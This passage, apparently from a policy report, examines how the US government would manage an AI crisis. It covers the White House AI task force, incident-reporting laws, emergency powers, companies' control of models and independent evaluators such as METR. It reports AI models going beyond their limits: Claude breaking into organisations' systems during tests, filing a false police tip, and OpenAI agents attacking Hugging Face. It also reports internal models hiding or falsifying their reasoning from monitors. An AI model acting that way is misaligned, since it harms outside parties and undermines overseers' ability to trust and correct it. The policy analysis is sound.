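The Force adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), starting a 120-day term that will end around 12 February 2027. By then, it is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. It has asked the president's outside science advisers to assess three areas: cybersecurity and infrastructure, biology and other technologies with both civilian and military uses, and the control of AI models. This puts biology back on the agenda, even though the June directives gave the health department no tasks.

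The leaders have divided up some of the work. According to Stan, Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the voluntary accord that AI companies signed in September, which Trump has called "morally binding". Michael is building a system for companies to give early warning of break-ins, jailbreaks and similar problems. Kupor told Curi that he would consult the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries first.

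The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders warned all AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but did not announce any penalty.

The main result so far is a set of dated commitments by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which the White House published on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by the same date. Stan notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

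These measures might prevent some accidents, but they do not establish who would manage one. The six companies do not include Amazon or Microsoft, whose cloud services a runaway model might well use. The warning system would help only if somebody passed each warning to the agency that could act on it, and reports on the Force's work do not explain who would do that. If the Force closes in February, the government will also need to find a permanent operator for the system.

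### Central command or shared responsibility

The case for central command is strongest where one agency's action could ruin another's. In a crisis like Robot Insurgency, the Pentagon could not confront China while the State Department was asking China for help. Somebody also has to decide whether to shut down a service that hospitals use and which account of events to give the public. A president who hears four different recommendations needs help comparing them.

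The dispute between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Cairncross over their responsibilities supports this argument. Curi also describes a cabinet divided between officials who want some oversight of new models, such as Bessent and Wiles, and others, such as Sacks and Michael, who fear that oversight would slow American companies. In an emergency, such a dispute could continue until the president settled it, unless the president had already authorized someone else to do so.

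A coordinator does not gain other officials' powers. Congress authorized the health secretary, not the director of national intelligence, to declare a public health emergency. Legal limits on domestic intelligence work would also restrict an intelligence chief, so if Clayton's office led the search for a runaway model on American companies' computers, it would need to leave much of the work to the FBI.

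The best argument for shared responsibility is that agencies already have the knowledge and contacts that a new central office would have to build. Bankers know whom to call at the Treasury, and state epidemiologists work with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention every flu season. People are more likely to report an odd event to an official they know than to a task force they have only read about. Several agencies looking at the same evidence may also catch a mistake that a single commander would miss. Kupor has suggested that the Force might end up dividing AI regulation among agencies, but he said it was too early to know.

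The arrangement works badly when an emergency falls outside every agency's usual work. In the hypothetical outbreak, the health department could do its job well and still leave the AI model running, because finding the model was not part of that job. Each agency might reasonably assume that another was dealing with the AI system.

Egan and colleagues propose a middle option, a permanent working group on AI and national security led jointly by the NSC and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which the president's science adviser runs. The agencies would keep their powers. The group would write plans listing which powers could be used against particular AI dangers and how to get a decision from senior officials. It would draw on the Commerce testing centre's evaluations and report to Congress, at first every quarter.

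Joint leadership would combine technical and security expertise, but the two leaders could disagree, each with a claim to be in charge. The proposal dates from November 2025, before the Treasury and the chief of staff became so influential in AI policy, and a group without them might write plans that nobody followed. The group would also need regular time from an NSC staff that has shrunk.

The 2025 defence act creates a Pentagon steering committee on the future of AI, co-chaired by the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to AGORA. An amendment proposed in June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would add exercises for AGI crises and written plans for a government response. Pentagon planners have long experience of this kind of work but would need help from civilian agencies to plan for a failed bank or an epidemic.

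The CNAS group would be more useful if it made a single official responsible for a short list of decisions and left the rest to the agencies. The list could include blaming a foreign state, asking a rival for help, shutting down a widely used model and making the first public statement. The Treasury would still deal with the banks and the health department with the patients, without waiting for permission. The official would also need a deputy with the same authority, since the official might be unreachable when the crisis starts.

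## What governments depend on AI companies for

An official with the authority to shut down a widely used AI model would still need someone to report that it was misbehaving, give investigators a copy and switch it off. In the United States, most people who can do these things work for private companies. Egan and colleagues call AI risk management "a public problem in private hands". By their figures, the United States has 74.4 percent of the world's AI computing power, and almost 94 percent of that is privately owned.

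Companies can help voluntarily, as Anthropic did when it warned officials about Mythos. Egan and colleagues expect such help to be insufficient as developers come to have more to lose from being open. They also point out that companies lack expertise in national security and have little commercial reason to protect it.

| What officials need | What a company may offer | What US law can compel | If the company refuses or delays |
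|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | A call before a release or after an incident | Reports of some serious incidents, under state law | A fine, up to $1 million per violation in California |
| Models and logs | Access for testers, and records of what a model did | Documents and data, by subpoena or warrant | Weeks or months in court |
| Engineers who know the system | Staff to work beside government testers | Testimony, but not technical work | Officials must find other specialists |
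| Computing power | Time on the company's chips | Priority over other customers, under emergency law | Officials can ask another cloud company |
| A shutdown | Switching off the model or closing an account | Case-by-case orders under laws written for other purposes | Officials must find and cut off the computers themselves |

### The information gap

Officials can try any model a company sells to the public, but they may never have seen the strongest models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. According to more than two dozen sources, these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely.

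The sources were anonymous, and some may have wanted to influence an argument inside the companies about whether to keep training new models. But the companies did not dismiss the concern in their replies. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back.

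Some employees want the companies to use future frontier models only internally. This would protect the public from misuse, but those models might never be reviewed under the June executive order. Officials would then know the least about the models that are hardest to control. Mills notes that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

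Companies may not know what their own models have done. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, the company started reviewing its old tests only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Within nine days, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests that should have had no internet connection.

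That review covered about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each test, but it missed some. In August, staff collecting transcripts for the independent evaluator METR came across another set, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then ran a much larger search, described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

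A government can hardly hope for a better partner than a company that searches this hard for its own mistakes and publishes them, but this one still took about seven months to notice a break-in. The search could also miss problems, because a blind spot in Claude could affect both the model under investigation and the one reading the transcripts. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version of it for human monitors, which would make transcripts less useful as evidence.

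A smaller incident in Philadelphia also went unnoticed for months. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks and perform them on randomly chosen web pages. One was on a police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the site's tip form, indicating it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it to detectives.

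Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the message, which the police had not known about. Even if they had read it, they would have had little reason to suspect an AI company. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) listed this kind of behaviour among several in which Claude had acted without permission on real websites, including some run by federal, state or local agencies. The company said it had briefed the White House and notified each agency.

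The false tip did no apparent harm, and nobody was urgently looking for it. If a model stole money or attacked a power company, the victims would complain. But they might not know that an AI system was responsible, and the developer might not connect their complaints with a test it had run weeks earlier.

### Reporting laws and the pace of a crisis

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report such incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar law in Illinois takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's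 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says the Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, AI agents had spread around the world within a week. A report on day 15 would have come too late for the response, while one on day three might have helped officials avoid blaming China. The 24-hour rule is fast enough for many emergencies, but it applies only once the developer recognises a danger to life. California's 15-day deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident. If that deadline had covered Anthropic's January break-in, a report in late August could still have been on time.

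The definition of an incident is a bigger problem than the deadline. Under the California law, loss of control of a model, or theft or unauthorised copying of its weights, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A developer whose model had copied itself to rented computers, and was running there without causing harm, might therefore have nothing to report. The developer would have to report a model that deceived it to get around monitoring in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but an investigation might take weeks to establish that.

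Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, had earlier written a broader bill, which the governor vetoed, and he called the narrower law a mistake. After the attack, OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The request may have been sincere, though a stricter law would also bind OpenAI's competitors.

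The European Union has dealt with this problem more directly. Developers of general-purpose models can sign its 2025 code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign commit to reporting serious security breaches within five days, including cases in which a model copies its own weights out of the company, whether or not anybody is hurt. They must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days.

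A California incident report goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services. That office or the state attorney general may send it to the federal government but does not have to, so the federal government could learn of an incident late even if the developer met every deadline. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small for the companies most likely to pay it. A developer counts as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so each fine is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

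The law does give officials a rare view of unreleased models. Large developers must send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The law also protects employees who report a serious danger to the attorney general or a federal authority, but only if their job is to assess or manage safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw something alarming would have to rely on general whistleblower law. A worried employee may be the government's quickest source of information when managers have decided to wait, and Egan and colleagues want Congress to pass stronger protections nationwide.

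### Getting the model, the logs and the engineers

Investigators who heard about an incident would next ask for the exact version of the model and the records of what it did. A willing developer could provide both within hours. If it refused, officials who suspected a crime could get a warrant. Federal law lets them require a communications or cloud provider to keep existing records for 90 days while they do so, and destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a serious crime. But officials cannot obtain logs that the company never kept or that it routinely deleted before anyone asked for them.

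California's experience with OpenAI suggests that forcing a company to disclose information can be slow. The state was still trying to find out what had happened in the Hugging Face attack when it sued OpenAI over that and similar incidents in November 2026, four months after the attack. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The office then issued subpoenas for details, and says it received little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. These are one side's allegations, and OpenAI may have had legal grounds for withholding some material.

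The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has broader powers to demand documents and testimony, but only to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices and a few other matters. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and sent similar demands to people at other AI companies, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

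Such an inquiry can establish whether a company misled its customers about safety, and the threat of one may encourage honesty. An inquiry is much less useful for stopping a model that is spreading. A company can ask the agency to narrow a demand, and if the company still refuses to comply, the agency has to go to court. A demand for a working copy of a frontier model with its safeguards removed would probably lead to a long dispute about trade secrets.

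The government can summon the engineers to answer questions, but it cannot order them to spend the night searching a model for a hidden fault. Borrowing them as temporary officials is slow. An engineer who might have caused the accident also has a constitutional right to refuse to give self-incriminating testimony. The company has no such right to withhold its records, but its lawyers may advise everyone to say as little as possible. Prosecutors can offer immunity, but they would have to decide within days whether to give up a possible case against someone who might be responsible.

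### Computing power and emergency orders

Government testers may need thousands of chips to examine a model quickly, and defenders may need more to search for flaws in software that the model is attacking. Several companies could supply these chips, so officials could turn to another if one refused. Officials have fewer options when they need a model shut down. The developer can turn off its own service, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June, and a cloud company can close a customer's account. If the developer also owns the data centre, as Google does, officials have no independent party to ask.

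No federal law gives any official a general power to turn off a dangerous model. In June, the Commerce Department relied on export controls instead. An old provision of the Communications Act lets the president close communications facilities during a war or threat of war. No one has tested whether the provision covers a data centre, or a threat that comes from software instead of a foreign state.

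The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the emergency law that people mention most often. When its main provisions are in force, the president can put government orders ahead of a company's other customers and decide how scarce materials, services and facilities are distributed. In a shortage of computing power, officials could use these powers to require a cloud company to serve government testers before its commercial customers.

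The act also allows the government to collect information from industry. President Biden used this power in a 2023 executive order to make developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the voluntary arrangements took over much of its role.

However, the act's power to set priorities explicitly excludes employment contracts, so it cannot make an engineer stay at work or join a government team. The Commerce Department's rules normally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply or makes only for its own use, and an unreleased model might fit the second description. Congress designed the act to make companies produce things for national defence. An order to stop running a model would stretch that purpose, and a company would probably challenge it in court. The criminal penalty for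 disobeying an order is up to a year in prison or a fine of $10,000. The fine would hardly deter a large developer, although the prison term might deter its managers.

An emergency order can't give the government knowledge that the company itself lacks. If a developer does not understand why its model hid what it was doing, the president can make the company hand over its files, but they will not explain the model's behavior.

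### When the supplier and the state disagree

The government also depends on AI companies in ordinary times, because it buys their models for its own work. This dependence led to a dispute in early 2026 between Anthropic and the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept its limits on those two uses.

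Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing the appeals court's opinion, reports that Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department in January to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept the language. According to press reports at the time, he also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude on the department's terms.

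Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the armed forces could not do without Claude and the second that it was too risky for them to use.

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's decision to designate it a supply chain risk and lost two to one in the federal appeals court in Washington on 25 September. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not meant for "a contractor's honest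 and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

In a related case, Judge Rita Lin had ruled against the government in August. She found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its criticism and had no articulable basis for believing that it would sabotage its model. Her ruling was still in effect when the appeals court ruled for the government on the department's separate order. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, that the full court would probably agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

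Both sides had a reasonable concern. Commanders do not want to discover during an operation that a supplier's terms forbid what they are doing, and voters did not elect Anthropic to decide how the armed forces fight. But a company that risks being blacklisted if it refuses has less reason to be frank with the government. It might agree to uses for which its model is unreliable, or hesitate to disclose a fault that officials could later hold against it.

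In an AI crisis, the Pentagon could urgently need help from engineers at a supplier it had excluded. The National Security Agency's use of Mythos suggests that officials can find ways around their own policy, but they may not be able to do so in the first hours of an emergency.

### BP and the Deepwater Horizon

The US government has depended before on a company to stop a disaster that the company had caused. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil poured into the Gulf of Mexico from a BP well for 87 days. *Deep Water* (2011), the report of the national commission that investigated the spill, describes officials who had legal authority over the response but lacked the equipment and knowledge to stop the leak. The Minerals Management Service was the only federal agency responsible for understanding deepwater wells. Its staff neither tried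 to judge whether BP's plans were likely to work nor suggested alternatives.

Officials first put the leak at 1,000 barrels a day, then at 5,000. The government's final estimate was between 53,000 and 62,000. The commission thought the low figures might have hindered attempts to stop the flow. In late May, BP tried and failed to force the oil back by pumping heavy drilling mud into the well.

Scientists from the national laboratories had joined the effort by then, but they had to learn about oil wells as they went. After the failure in May, they questioned BP's analyses much more aggressively and consulted other oil companies. When BP closed a new cap on 15 July, the pressure inside was lower than expected. This could have meant that oil was escaping underground, and some government scientists wanted to reopen the well. Paul Hsieh of the US Geological Survey modelled the oil reservoir overnight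 and found that an intact well could produce the same reading. Officials left the cap closed, and it held.

Government experts could therefore check BP's work on the most important decision, but it had taken them most of the 12 weeks since the explosion to be able to do so. An AI crisis might be over, or out of control, in far less time. It would also be harder to handle. The well stayed in one place and scientists could apply physics they already understood to a pressure reading, whereas a model could be running in several countries and its own developer might not be able to explain its behaviour. BP was also legally responsible for stopping the spill under federal direction, while no law gives a developer the equivalent duty for a runaway model.

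### Voluntary commitments and outside auditors

The Trump administration has responded to this dependence with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord relies largely on the safety teams and outside auditors that six companies have promised to put in place by 31 December.

The best argument for this approach is that it can start immediately and change with the technology. Scott Kupor, one of the leaders of the president's AI task force, told Curi that rigid rules based on today's knowledge could have unintended consequences. He and other officials also believe that securities law gives audits and direct reports to company boards legal force. If an auditor told the board of a listed company that its safeguards were failing, and the company kept telling investors that they worked, shareholders and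 regulators could sue. Anthropic went public this autumn, so this argument applies to at least one of the main developers.

Securities law protects investors, so it gives a board much more reason to worry about a danger that would hurt the share price than about one that would mainly hurt other people. A lawsuit also comes after the damage. The companies choose and presumably pay their auditors, who may not want to lose a large client. An audit can establish whether a developer keeps proper logs and has somebody on call at night, both of which would help in a crisis, but the auditor will probably not be there when a model escapes.

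### Private regulators

Governments could also let private bodies write and enforce the rules. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier AI* (2025), Dean Ball, later a White House adviser, proposes that government license private organisations to set safety standards. Developers could choose to join one, and those that met its standards would get protection from some lawsuits. Nuclear plant operators created a similar arrangement after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which they send experienced staff to inspect one another's plants.

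A private body could pay salaries closer to those of AI companies and revise its standards in weeks. Competing companies might also tell it about near misses that they would hide from a prosecutor. Egan and colleagues make the more modest suggestion that the government's planned centre for sharing information about AI security threats include representatives of the AI industry.

The main objection is that developers would choose, fund and staff their own regulator. If several bodies competed for members, a developer could pick the most lenient. The nuclear institute has worked partly because a public agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can shut a plant whose operators ignore the institute's advice. A private AI regulator without the backing of such an agency could expel a member, but expulsion might not matter much to a company in the lead.

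### Mandatory access

Congress could instead require developers to give government testers their models and records. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would make developers of advanced models take part in an Energy Department testing programme. A company that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

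Of these measures, only a legal duty would work on a developer with something to hide. It would also help honest companies, because reporting a serious fault would not put them at a disadvantage against competitors that stayed silent. Egan and colleagues want the White House science office and the Commerce testing centre to prepare a plan for mandatory testing and information sharing in case voluntary arrangements prove inadequate, but they do not recommend imposing a duty immediately. Given what California alleges about OpenAI, that plan now seems overdue.

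The strongest objection to a government right to inspect any model is that an administration could use it against a company it disliked. Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticism. Collecting the most dangerous models in one government office would also give foreign spies an attractive target. The Commerce centre's staff of about 30 could not examine everything developers would have to send.

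A narrower law would avoid much of this. It could require developers to report escapes and break-ins even when nobody was hurt, to keep the relevant logs and model version, and to admit government testers within a day of a serious incident. A judge could review each demand afterwards. Such a law would give officials little warning about models that had not yet caused trouble, so they would still need the voluntary reviews before release.

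### A state-run project

The most radical way to end this dependence would be for the government to build AGI itself. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended developing AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Officials running such a project would not need a company's permission to read the logs or turn off the computers. Its engineers would already have security clearances, and it could delay a dangerous experiment without losing customers to a competitor.

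Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a crash programme of this kind would alarm rivals. China could see it as an attempt to gain a permanent military advantage and respond with sabotage or worse. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought raise a domestic danger in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They think merging the leading projects would give too much power to whoever controlled the result, and tentatively conclude that it would be a mistake.

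The project would also have to recruit most of its staff from the companies and rent or seize most of its computers from them, so the government would depend on them for years. Unless Congress banned private development at the same time, companies would keep building frontier models, and officials would still need to know what those models were doing. A state-run project could also have accidents. Its managers would have the same reasons as a company's to play down a failure, and they could classify the evidence.

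## What independent researchers and civil society contribute

Companies and government departments that build powerful models have reasons to play down the models' failures. Non-profit evaluators, universities, charities and journalists can question both. But they cannot force anyone to answer, so they depend on companies to share evidence, and they need officials to act on what they find.

### Four kinds of help

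Some of these groups test models. SecureBio, a non-profit, specialises in biological risks. METR, another non-profit, based in Berkeley, California, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, particularly in software and AI research. Its staff have also attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, to find out what those systems would miss. This work is especially relevant to a crisis because a developer would probably notice through monitoring that a model was escaping.

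Evaluators also check companies' claims. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how its employees used the model. METR found the survey too small and its answer options too crude to show much, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on other evidence, including its own tests. An official who read only the company's report would have reached the right conclusion for poor reasons, and might have trusted the same method in later reports.

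Outside groups supply government with staff, plans and technical help. RAND runs crisis exercises, and universities can lend specialists to agencies. The Institute for Law & AI and its partners proposed a reserve of AI experts about seven months before the White House ordered one. METR partners with the UK AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR said it wanted all its main lines of research to help governments track risks.

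Finally, local newspapers, radio stations, charities and religious groups can reach people who ignore official statements or never receive them.

| Contribution | Who does it | Who pays | How they get access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | METR, SecureBio | Mainly donors, with free use of models from companies | Agreements with developers |
| Checking companies' claims | METR, and other evaluators that a developer lets in | Donors in METR's case | Internal documents and interviews, if the developer agrees |
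| Staff and plans for government | RAND, universities, legal and policy groups | Government contracts, grants and donors | Invitations and temporary assignments |
| Reaching the public | Local press, charities, religious groups | Customers, donors and sometimes taxpayers | Local contacts and public information |

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving evaluators access. In October 2026 it announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can read the unpublished material and tell the public what they conclude.

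### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's largest published test of this approach concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Officials need to know this because faster research leaves them less time to prepare for a developer's next model.

METR's evaluation of Anthropic lasted from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. The evaluators held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and headcount, and forecasts for a future model. They did not ask for or receive the unreleased models themselves, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*,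 and Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether the answer is right. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

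The estimate rests partly on an index that combines the results of many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen in two periods:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before then

METR estimated that Anthropic's models had progressed about 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions, such as different ones about how the difficulty of the tests is distributed, gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One possible reason for the gap is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was.

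METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. A researcher who can set up ten experiments in a day may still have to wait for the computers to run them, and all ten may fail.

Readers cannot check much of this. Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether a finding depended on it. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other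 AI developers".

This reason has some merit, because details of how to speed up AI research would be valuable to competitors, including Chinese ones, and spreading them could worsen the problem METR was investigating. But a company could give the same reason for removing something embarrassing, and outsiders could not tell the difference. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, which helps a little. It also acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

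METR's access revealed a gap between what Anthropic told the public and what it thought privately. In its public risk report in August, the company said AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, according to Brinsa, the company put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators.

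In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The public report gave readers little reason to suspect this. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, so METR's review may not have been the cause.

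### What officials could do with the published part

The most direct use is setting deadlines. Scale AI's chemistry test for the Commerce Department's testing centre took 20 months to produce. If the next test takes as long and models improve at twice the old rate, they will make what used to be 40 months of progress before it is finished. At 1.3 times the old rate the figure would be 26 months, and at three times it would be 60. Progress in chemistry may not match the index, but even 26 months is a reason to start sooner.

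An official could also ask OpenAI and Google for the same measurements, or ask Anthropic when most of its employees started using its newest internal model. METR used these dates to place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. Officials could use them to see how far the models they have tested lag behind the ones the company already uses internally.

The published part is much less useful for judging whether the acceleration will continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, the part a forecaster would most want to read. He endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the missing material. The assessment also does not show whether any particular model is dangerous, since METR did not try the unreleased ones.

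Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to request the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, accepting that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and calling this a trade-off that the company continued to assess (White, 2026). Byrne replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that Anthropic could still show them to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026).

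Byrne's argument is hard to rebut, because Anthropic has already shared the material with a small non-profit and so evidently believes that some outsiders can keep it confidential. Anthropic might reasonably doubt that a committee of politicians could, but it could instead show the report to the technical staff of the UK AI Security Institute, who already test its models, and let them advise the committee. White's letter mentions the company's work with the institute, but not whether the institute has seen the full report.

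### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said its investigation found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

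The three disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak wrote separately that OpenAI had told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

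OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company gave no reason more specific than a breach of trust. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job is to brief an evaluator can still send the evaluator something they shouldn't. Outsiders can't settle the matter without seeing the messages and the rules that applied to them.

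The case could affect what governments learn even if OpenAI was right about the rules. The researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. An engineer who saw three colleagues lose their jobs might send every answer through the legal department, or answer only the question asked. METR published its report on the Hugging Face incident in late August, but California was still trying to get details from OpenAI in November. METR was investigating a narrower question, the agents' behaviour, but the company had also invited it to investigate, and staff were willing to explain things. Evaluators would lose much of that advantage if staff became more cautious.

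The law gives these employees little protection. California protects certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the state attorney general or a federal authority. METR is neither, so employees may be safer reporting a catastrophe to the government than explaining a log file to an evaluator their employer has invited. A developer and an evaluator could reduce the risk to employees by agreeing in writing, before an investigation starts, what staff may share and who decides when it is unclear. Legislators could also protect employees who answer an evaluator's questions in good faith.

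### Reaching people when official channels fail

In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, RAND's Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) argue that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of advanced AI in time, partly because most of the effects will appear in places the state does not directly control. They think businesses and civic groups can sometimes compensate for gaps in government action. Their findings, which they describe as early, draw on five tabletop exercises and interviews with people in business and civil society.

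A false alarm in Hawaii shows why a government needs more than one way to reach people. In January 2018, the state's emergency agency mistakenly sent phones a warning of an incoming missile. The agency and a member of Congress posted denials on Twitter about 13 minutes later, but the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones. In the meantime, people who hadn't seen or heard about the posts still expected a missile.

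The phones might also stop working. Hurricane Maria disabled about 95 percent of Puerto Rico's mobile phone sites in September 2017. The AM radio station WAPA stayed on the air, and the American Red Cross asked for 50 amateur radio operators to help with communications.

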